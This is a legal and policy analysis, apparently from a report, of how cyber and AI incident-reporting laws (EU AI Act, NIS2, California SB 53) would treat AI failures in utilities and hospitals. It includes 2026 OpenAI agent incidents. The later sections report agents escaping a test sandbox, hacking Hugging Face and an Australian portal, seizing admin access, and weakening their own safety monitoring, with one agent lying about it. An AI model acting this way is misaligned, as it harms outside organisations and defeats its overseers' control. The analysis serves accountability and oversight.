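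The person who notices a fault may also fail to recognise it as something to report. Joe Weiss, an engineer and consultant on industrial control systems, has argued this for years, most recently with Eilts and Lynn (2026) in *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* Darrell Eilts, the chief information officer of New Orleans's water utility, observes that operations staff can tell when a process is behaving strangely but are not trained to consider computer causes. Security staff have that training but do not know how the process normally behaves. The article gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. For more than a year, the Iranians mistook the damage for ordinary equipment trouble.

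Weiss is an advocate with a consulting business in the field, and the article recommends training by the few experts who can identify such incidents. Some of the evidence comes from Weiss's private database, which outsiders cannot check. It lists nearly 20 million control system incidents, with more than 30,000 deaths. In an earlier Control Global column, *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity incident reporting is not working*, Weiss counted more than 1,500 incidents in the electric sector and 150 in water. Unless those counts have grown enormously, nearly all of the 20 million come from other sectors. The definition of a cyber incident is also very broad. Eilts would count a fault anywhere in a glucose monitor's sensors, software or wireless link.

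Weiss has better evidence in the US Department of Energy's public reports. Since 2018, utilities have reported more than 200 complete losses of monitoring or control lasting at least 30 minutes, and the department classed fewer than five as cyber-related. The utilities still reported them because this category applies whatever the cause. The department's label may be correct under its own instructions, which describe a cyber event as an attack. The figures therefore support the claim about naming better than any claim that events went unreported. Naming matters more under a rule such as CIP-008, where an event that staff attribute to equipment failure never reaches the people who would decide whether to report it.

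Eilts and Lynn also suggest that companies may give more weight to the regulatory burden and bad publicity of calling an event cyber-related than to the benefits of identifying it correctly. This is plausible, but they present it as a subject for research and do not test it.

AI seems likely to widen the gap because the people who understand the model are a third group, often employed by the supplier. In Case B, an operations engineer who noticed odd water quality would probably check the dosing pumps. Security staff would find valid logins and genuine sensor readings. Neither group would have much reason to examine how the controller achieves its score.

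### Can a law require reports of what nobody knows?

A company cannot report a failure it has not noticed, and fining it afterwards for its silence would not have protected anyone at the time. Stricter reporting deadlines therefore would not help in these cases. Cutting CIRCIA's deadline from 72 hours to 24, for example, would not reveal Case C any sooner. Other legal measures might still help.

A law can, however, require the company to look for problems. US drinking-water law makes utilities take samples, and without those samples they would not know about many of the violations they report. The law can also treat a company as knowing what it ought to have known. Under the US rules on breaches of health data, a hospital is treated as having discovered a breach on the first day it would have known about it with reasonable diligence.

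A diligence test would be hard to apply to AI at present. Sidhu and colleagues found no standardised requirements for monitoring AI incidents, so a court would have little to compare a hospital's efforts with. A specific duty to measure would be clearer. Babic and colleagues propose one for medical devices: manufacturers would update the FDA each quarter if they had substantially changed the training data or the conditions of use. The update could also cover performance in different groups of patients. They accept that the patients a device is used on may change without the manufacturer's knowledge, which is a good reason to put part of the duty on the hospital that sees them.

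Requiring measurement would also remove an incentive to avoid testing. If the reporting deadline runs only from actual knowledge, a hospital that tests its model every month may acquire duties that a hospital that never tests avoids. A company's lawyers could then reasonably advise it to limit its testing.

Monitoring takes considerable work, particularly for a small utility without specialist staff, because somebody has to collect the outcomes and investigate the alarms. In Chen and colleagues' data, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised for AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. Regulators would also have to decide how large a decline should count and choose measurements that the system is not already rewarded for. A duty to monitor would accomplish nothing in Case B if the utility could satisfy it by counting alarms.

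### Who would notice, and when

In Case A, the control room staff notice within seconds because the whole system stops. Under the US electricity rules, they know the loss of monitoring is reportable once it has lasted 30 minutes. Finding the cause takes longer and requires someone who can read the agent's logs, because security staff looking for an intruder would see only a valid account. If the agent had shut down only the alarm software, the screens might have looked normal, as they did in Ohio in 2003, and the company might not have known for an hour or more.

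The first clue in Case B is the lower chemical bill, perhaps within a few weeks, but the manager who sees it will probably take it as good news. Customer complaints about the water, or a sample a technician takes somewhere unusual, are more likely to reveal the problem. A single complaint would not give the utility a reasonable belief that it had a reportable incident. It would first have to test more of the network, rule out the pumps and pipes, and then think to check what the controller was being rewarded for. Nine weeks is not surprisingly long for this.

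Nurses in Case C may notice individual patients whom the model failed to flag, but they expect it to miss some, and no nurse sees enough of them to work out a rate. The hospital has the best chance of detecting the decline if it counts misses every month. In month five it would count 32 or 33, up from the usual 20, which would be hard to attribute to luck. By then the model would have missed 37.5 extra patients. If the final diagnoses took two months to arrive, the hospital would not have the same evidence until month seven, after 70 extra misses. A hospital that reviewed the model once a year could easily learn of the decline only after all 90 extra misses, and one that relied on its supplier or on outside researchers might wait for years.

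## Incident laws written for AI

Some newer laws require companies to report AI failures even when there is no evidence of an intruder or changed data. Those two requirements kept Cases B and C out of most cyber rules. The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the newer laws, and three US states have passed laws covering companies that train the most powerful models. All of these laws would still not cover most failures at a utility or hospital, mainly because they require severe harm and place most duties on the company that built the AI.

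### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four harms. Sidhu and colleagues quote the full definition. In short, the harms are:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination;
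- serious harm to property or the environment.

An AI system can malfunction without an intruder. In draft guidance issued in September 2025, the European Commission proposed a broad reading of "malfunction". According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the term could include a significant drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. Accuracy drops in Case C, and the agent's shutdown in Case A was unexpected. On this reading, the AI Act covers wrong behaviour by an unaltered system, which is hard to fit under security law.

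The word "indirectly" also broadens what must be reported. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes an example from the draft in which an AI system analyses a patient's case wrongly, and the harm follows only after a clinician makes a decision. The incident would still be reportable, so a company could not avoid reporting it by arguing that a human made the final decision.

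The condition for infrastructure is much stricter, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. Most outages end, and even the blackout of August 2003 would be hard to call irreversible, because operators restored the supply. The Act does not define "irreversible", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised much of the definition as vague. A long blackout could still count under another heading if somebody died or property suffered serious harm. A serious outage without either would probably not count, although reporting rules for infrastructure exist largely to catch such outages.

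The Act also has no category for near misses. Gomez and colleagues find that each of the four harms must have occurred to be reportable, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. This fits poorly with the first aim listed for the duty in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which is an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns early. A report on the first death can still be an early warning for other operators of the same product, although it can't prevent that first death.

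### Who reports, and how fast

The main duty falls on the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, a category the Act defines by the system's purpose. *Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report to the market surveillance authority, the national agency that enforces the Act, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure.

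A provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Operators of high-risk systems, called deployers, must monitor them in use and keep the logs. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). *The Law of Stop* proposes that they tell the provider and the authorities at the same time. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The two-day limit can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a utility that took the full 24 hours would leave its provider one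 day to report.

Providers must also collect data on how their systems perform after sale. This duty goes further than anything in the cyber rules, but its value depends on what the provider chooses to measure.

#### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

The high-risk category for infrastructure covers AI "safety components" used in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI tool that a grid company uses for any other purpose is outside this category, even if it fails badly.

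*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, clarified this term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency.

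The preamble matters for Case A because an agent that repairs data feeds looks like automation. The company would have to ask whether the agent's failure could endanger people. It arguably could, since the agent is able to blank a control room's screens. But the agent must also be a "component" of a product or AI system, and a general repair tool may not be one.

The controller in Case B is more likely to count as a safety component, because wrong chemical doses can make people ill. Its supplier might market it as a way to save chemicals, but the test based on the effects of failure does not depend on the supplier's description. However, the AI Act's original preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A controller that sets every dose may well be necessary, in which case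 it would not fit that description.

### How an AI failure can return to a cyber rule

Lawmakers wanted to spare companies from reporting the same event twice. Article 73(9) of the AI Act therefore narrows the reporting duty for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in infrastructure, if the provider already has equivalent duties under other EU law. Under the AI Act, that provider has to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

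The draft guidance treats the main EU cyber rules as equivalent. Taylor Wessing lists NIS2, DORA and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive among the laws the guidance names. According to Latham & Watkins, companies in those sectors would report everything under their sector's own rules except fundamental-rights violations.

This can send an AI failure back to a rule that does not cover it. Suppose that the controller in Case B makes several people seriously ill:

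1. The illnesses make the malfunction a serious incident under the AI Act.
2. Drinking water is a NIS2 sector, so on the draft's approach the AI Act requires a report only if the incident breached fundamental rights.
3. NIS2 requires a report only if the event compromised data or a digital service. The controller was running throughout, and its data was genuine.
4. Unless another law applies, nobody has to report the illnesses.

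The Critical Entities Resilience Directive could close the gap only if the utility was on its country's list of critical organisations and the drift in water quality amounted to a significant disruption.

#### Whose duties have to be equivalent

The wording of Article 73(9) does not fully support the draft. It limits the reporting duty for systems sold or put into service by "providers that are subject to" equivalent obligations, whereas Latham & Watkins describe an exemption for whole sectors. NIS2 usually binds the utility because of the service it supplies. A company that only sells controllers to utilities may have no NIS2 duty. In that case, the exemption would not apply, and the company would have to report the illnesses under the AI Act in the normal way.

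The exemption could still apply if the utility had built the controller itself, since it would then be both the provider under the AI Act and the organisation bound by NIS2. It could also apply if the supplier was subject to NIS2 for an unrelated reason, such as selling cloud computing. NIS2 would require that supplier to report disruptions to its cloud service, but might not require it to report a fault in a customer's treatment plant. Read literally, Article 73(9) would still release the supplier from its duty to report that fault under the AI Act.

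The word "equivalent" offers the best answer to both problems. If one law requires a company to report an event and another does not, their duties can hardly be equivalent for that event. This reading also fits the article's purpose of avoiding double reporting, because a company would report such an event only once. However, deciding equivalence event by event would give companies less certainty than a list of exempt sectors, and certainty was one of the reasons for issuing guidance. The narrower exemption seems the better reading, but a company that relied on the draft would have a respectable defence.

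The Commission's guidance cannot change the law, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft eight weeks late and asked for examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting rules (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The consultation closed on 7 November 2025. As of early December 2026, the Commission appeared not to have published a final version.

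### A duty with almost nothing to apply to

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. The July amendments did not change that date but postponed the Act's rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers and deployers must do. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

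For infrastructure, the duty in Article 73 has almost no practical effect before December 2027. One could argue that it already binds providers because anyone can check whether a system is on the list of high-risk uses, but the article that gives the list its legal effect is among those postponed. The amended transitional rule also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates from the whole Act, including Article 73, unless the design changes significantly from then on. The requirement that deployers inform providers is postponed as well.

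The exemption will still apply after that date. A supplier that sold a water controller in 2026 and never redesigned it would have no duty to report the controller's failures in 2029. The preamble to the amendments extends the exemption to further units of the same model, so the supplier could keep selling it without taking on that duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could include systems used by some municipal utilities and public hospitals.

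Unchanged systems are also the most prone to degrade unnoticed. A supplier that retrained a drifting model might bring it under the Act, if retraining counted as a significant change in design, while one that let it decline would keep the exemption. The rule is meant to spare companies from recertifying old products, which is reasonable, but incident reports cost much less than recertification, and lawmakers could have treated them separately.

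The amendments also stopped Article 73 from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching duties to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

### General-purpose models

A separate duty already applies to providers of the largest general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and often power AI agents. Article 55 of the AI Act covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports.

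Article 55 doesn't specify a reporting deadline in days. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for its signatories. These run from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| What the incident caused | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
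| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Signatories must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The exemption in Article 73(9) does not apply to Article 55. If a grid company's agent runs on one of these models and causes a serious incident, the model's provider must report it even if NIS2 also covers the grid company. This is the clearest way the AI Act avoids the loop. However, the provider may never find out about the incident. It can see the requests its model receives and the answers it returns, but not what happened in the control room, and it sees even less if the customer runs a downloaded copy.

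The Code of Practice addresses near misses indirectly. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a near miss matters under the Code only if the company has reasonable grounds to think it materially undermines the case for the model's safety, a judgement the company makes about its own product. The AI Office would then learn of it most quickly through an update to the company's safety documents, not through an incident report.

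### Critical safety incidents in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require reports on "critical safety incidents". The three laws share four categories, which Sidhu and colleagues quote from the Californian text:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or modification, resulting in death or bodily injury;
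2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. a death or injury that results from losing control of such a model;
4. deception of a developer by its own frontier model to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the category on stolen or altered weights requires an unauthorised act, so an incident does not generally need an intruder. Gomez and colleagues point out that deception is the only category that requires no confirmed harm, though deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

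The threshold for catastrophic risk is very high. Under California's definition, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or to do damage to property that exceeds $1 billion. The model must also have done one of several specified things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An agent that caused a $2 billion blackout by misunderstanding its task might not have done any of these things. Because the harm must come from a single incident, small harms with a common cause can't be added together, which Gomez and colleagues identify as a gap.

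Loss of control has no such minimum, since an injury to one person is enough, but SB 53 does not define it. The term plainly covers a model that resists its developer's attempts to stop it. It is much less certain that the term covers an agent that does more than a customer asked.

These laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

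A utility that uses a frontier model therefore has no duty to report under any of the three laws, and the developer may not know what the utility knows. California lets members of the public report, so a utility's engineers could choose to tell the state themselves. The category on deception protects only the developer's own controls, so it would not cover an agent that deceived a customer, for example by hiding its actions from a grid company's operators.

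There is a reasonable case for this design, since the state laws aim at disasters that a few very capable models might cause, and a developer is well placed to notice when its model behaves dangerously. But legislators did not write the laws to monitor the reliability of water plants, so a state can have a law on AI incidents and still receive no reports about most of the AI in its infrastructure.

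### Reporting duties elsewhere

Few other governments have gone as far as the EU. Schwab and colleagues searched for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and the UK. They excluded the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. In August 2026, they reported finding 27 operative provisions on serious incidents and confirmed 78 cases where a provision was absent.

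The 27 provisions include recommendations and parts of bills that no parliament has passed, so not all of them are legal duties. The 78 absences appear to be individual laws and policy documents in which the researchers found no reporting provision. They cannot be jurisdictions, as there were only twenty. The researchers recorded an absence only after completing a fixed search and asking an outside expert whether they had missed anything. They counted a provision only if it concerned harm that had occurred, which left out rules that cover only near misses.

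Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting provisions: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had only those in EU law. Of the 27 provisions, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force required companies that build general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

Some countries send AI incident reports through channels they built for other purposes, and the researchers found a problem there much like the EU's loop. These channels keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however severe it is. South Korea has a general AI law, but the country's only provision for reporting AI incidents is in voluntary guidance for financial companies, which report through the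 existing system for financial incidents. The guidance is unusually broad in one respect, because a concern that an incident may occur is enough to trigger a report.

Countries can adapt reporting systems built for other purposes to cover AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to report suspicions arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, so that it can identify those reports later. India's cybersecurity agency includes AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report within six hours. But both changes concern people misusing AI, so neither would help with an AI system that fails on its own.

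The survey covered only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so it contains little about narrow systems such as a dosing controller or a hospital's prediction model. These might fall under older laws on products or medical devices.

### Cases A to C under the AI laws

**Case A is not reportable under these laws.** The loss of monitoring ended after 40 minutes, so it was not irreversible, and it hurt nobody. The agent also may not be a high-risk system. In the United States, the transmission company is not a frontier developer, and even if the agent ran on a frontier model, the shutdown caused no injury and involved no deception. This gap matters little because NIS2 and the US electricity rules already cover the shutdown.

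**Whether Case B must be reported depends on the harm it caused and who built the controller.** If the water drifted off target for nine weeks without seriously harming anyone's health, property or the environment, there is no serious incident. If people became seriously ill and the controller counts as a safety component, a separate supplier would probably have to report under the text of Article 73(9), though not under the draft's sector-wide approach. A utility that built the controller itself could argue that only NIS2 applied. Article 73 would not apply to a controller already on sale before December 2027 and not redesigned since, unless its supplier intended it for public authorities. The US state laws don't apply, because a dosing controller is not a frontier model.

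**Case C comes closest to the AI Act's definition, but under the Act another law then governs it.** A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% is a significant drop in accuracy, and the harm can be indirect. A reasonable likelihood that the system caused serious harm is also enough, which helps when nobody can identify the victims. If one in 20 of the extra misses leads to serious harm, the chance that none of the 90 patients is seriously harmed is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. A provider that knew these figures could hardly call harm unlikely, although a regulator would have to accept a statistical argument in place of a named patient.

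However, a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate is probably a medical device, and for medical devices Article 73(10) limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. Other incidents fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which suits Case C better than any cyber rule. Its definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance. Manufacturers must already report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious in themselves, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. But the manufacturer must first learn of the decline, and in Case C the hospital holds the records that would reveal it.

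## How the rules handled OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

The AI laws place most of their reporting duties on developers, and a series of incidents involving agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested those duties in 2026. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Others entered an Australian government website and weakened OpenAI's own safety monitoring. Much of what the public knows about these events comes from voluntary statements, journalists and state investigators. Few, if any, reporting duties clearly applied to OpenAI.

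### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its products and confined the agents to computers that were supposed to have no open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test.

The table lists the duties each company may have had at each stage. It omits the US statute CIRCIA because its implementing rule was not yet in force.

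| Date | Event | OpenAI's duty | Hugging Face's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start leaving each other messages without OpenAI's approval | None | None |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access | Probably none | None |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but the test continues | Probably none | None |
| 4–5 July | An internal service fails, and staff find that agents had taken control of it | Probably none | None |
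| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None until OpenAI knows | Possible under NIS2 and data-breach laws, once it knows |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | None until OpenAI knows | The public post was probably voluntary |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds the link, tells Hugging Face and publishes a statement | Arguably a report to the EU by 25 July and to California by 4 August | Possibly an update to earlier reports |

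For Hugging Face, this was a breach in the ordinary sense, like Case D. An outsider entered its production systems without permission, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had informed law enforcement and would contact affected parties "as required". Data-breach laws generally apply only to personal data, and the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. NIS2 could have applied if Hugging Face counts as a cloud provider, which is plausible because it hosts customers' applications. A cloud provider must report a suspected attack that compromises customers' data, however few users it affects.

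Hugging Face could not have told a regulator who was responsible, because it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Until then, Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and OpenAI had evidence that its agents had misbehaved, but neither company could explain the whole event.

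### What OpenAI knew beforehand

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to agents using an internal software service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use of the same service made it fail. OpenAI repaired the service and told the supplier about a flaw the agents had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

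As far as OpenAI's staff knew at the time, none of this breached anyone else's systems. The company's investigation later found that in May, agents had also used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials in work unrelated to the July attack.

The event of 4–5 July came closest to a reportable cyber incident. The agents had given themselves administrator access that OpenAI had not granted, so they probably acted without lawful authority even on the narrow reading of CIRCIA's authority test. OpenAI would find it hard to claim the exclusion for good-faith work, because it had asked the agents to attack practice targets, not its own network. But even if CIRCIA had applied to OpenAI, the damage would probably have been too small to require a report. A research tool was unavailable for a few days, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers or products.

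OpenAI would have had a weaker argument about damage on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials for internal systems. That access could well count as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

A duty to report the earlier signs would also have raised the question of whose knowledge triggers it. One team saw the messages in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. With a 15-day deadline like California's, a report on the late-May sighting would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face.

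### Did California's law require a report?

California's SB 53 was in force throughout, and it applies to OpenAI. The break-in did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic damage, which rules out three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated flatly that the law did not require a report and gave two reasons, neither of which quite matches the statute. It said the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but the category on deception requires no harm. It also said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed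 its test to measure hacking.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each element of the category and reaches a more cautious conclusion. Its reading follows the statute closely, but Arnold and Llerena wrote it in July, before OpenAI had published most of the facts.

**Deception.** Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. On another view, the agents had simply used every means available, and public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI's August report has evidence for both views. Agents used forged credentials to gain administrator access to OpenAI's systems, which deceived a computer, though not a person. But one agent wrote, in reasoning OpenAI could read, that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", so it was hardly hiding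 its doubts.

Arnold and Llerena thought any deception arguably fell outside the exclusion for tests, because nobody had designed this test to provoke an attack on a real company. This seems right, and KQED's account goes wrong mainly on this point.

**Catastrophic risk.** The incident must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest element to satisfy. Nobody was hurt, and the financial losses were far below the law's $1 billion threshold. But OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the statute lists both as conduct that could lead to such harm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. After saying this, the company would find it awkward to argue that the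 incident demonstrated no material increase in risk.

The argument that OpenAI had a duty to report was therefore stronger by late August than Arnold and Llerena could have known, though OpenAI could still have defended not reporting. It would have had to decide by 4 August, 15 days after it discovered the link and three weeks before it published its findings. Arnold and Llerena criticise the law because a company may need to investigate before it can tell whether the trigger applies, even though the report is supposed to produce that information.

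Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed a report. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state's emergency office does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027. KQED reported that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED did not name those authorities. SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The break-in might appear in one of these summaries even if it was not a critical safety incident.

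### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by the agency and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

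OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

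OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. It may not have known about the breach for the first 54 of those days, in which case a deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach would not have helped. But it did know for the other 29 days. Under a 72-hour reporting duty, its report would have been due by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it sent the email. A legal duty would probably also have named a recipient, so the news would not have gone to an inbox for tips.

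Probably no existing reporting duty applied. Cyber reporting rules generally bind the organisation whose systems an intruder enters. Here that was Services Australia, which could not report a breach it did not know about. Australia's privacy law requires notification when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, but OpenAI had found no sign that its agent reached any personal information. SB 53 probably did not require a report either, because nobody was injured and there is no indication that the agent deceived OpenAI.

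The Australian government has accepted the recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, although Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented the result as a decision to make reporting compulsory. The reporting would include "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, so it could cover an agent that pursues an unintended goal without breaking into anything. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

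### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

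These cases resemble Case A more than the break-in does. The agents were working for their own operator and went beyond what it had asked, but they harmed no one outside the company. Under the cyber rules, OpenAI could make the same argument about authority as the transmission company in Case A, and it would have a stronger argument that the damage was too small to report. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm, and these incidents caused none.

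SB 53 comes closer, because its category on deception requires no harm and mentions monitoring. An agent that weakened the monitoring because it misread an instruction did not deceive anyone, so the case without a denial probably falls outside the category. The case with a false denial is harder to classify, because the law covers a model that uses deception *to* subvert controls or monitoring, and this agent lied only after it had weakened the monitoring. One could argue that the lie helped keep the monitoring weak, since a developer that believes the denial will be slower to restore it. Even then, the incident would have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's suggestion that the behaviour was benign is evidence against that.

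So the rules probably did not require anyone to report either case, although an agent that disables its monitoring and lies about it is one of the things a safety regulator would most want to know about.

### What OpenAI chose to disclose

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). Most dated from May or June. These disclosures went well beyond what the law clearly required, and the technical report on Hugging Face contains far more detail than a short statutory notice would. After the break-in, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

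However, when disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what to disclose and when. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity on the site for weeks.

A state investigation produced a larger number. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials had told the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing. The two counts may use different definitions and cover different periods, so the difference does not mean that OpenAI concealed 61 comparable cases. The state obtained the higher figure by asking for it, and it says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

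### The lawsuit and the investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Smalley, the complaint relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, not on a failure to report under SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. It is seeking a court order, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published its findings, notified the affected organisations and set up a framework for further disclosures. It also said the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

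Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August as part of an investigation into the company's oversight and safeguards (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Other states have asked OpenAI to preserve documents. These investigations can produce more information than an incident report, but they began only after the break-in was public.

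The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents hacked other companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission was still studying their answers. Formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

The AI Act might have required OpenAI to file a report within five days of 20 July. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets that deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says that the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype it never intended to release, which fits the exemption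 well.

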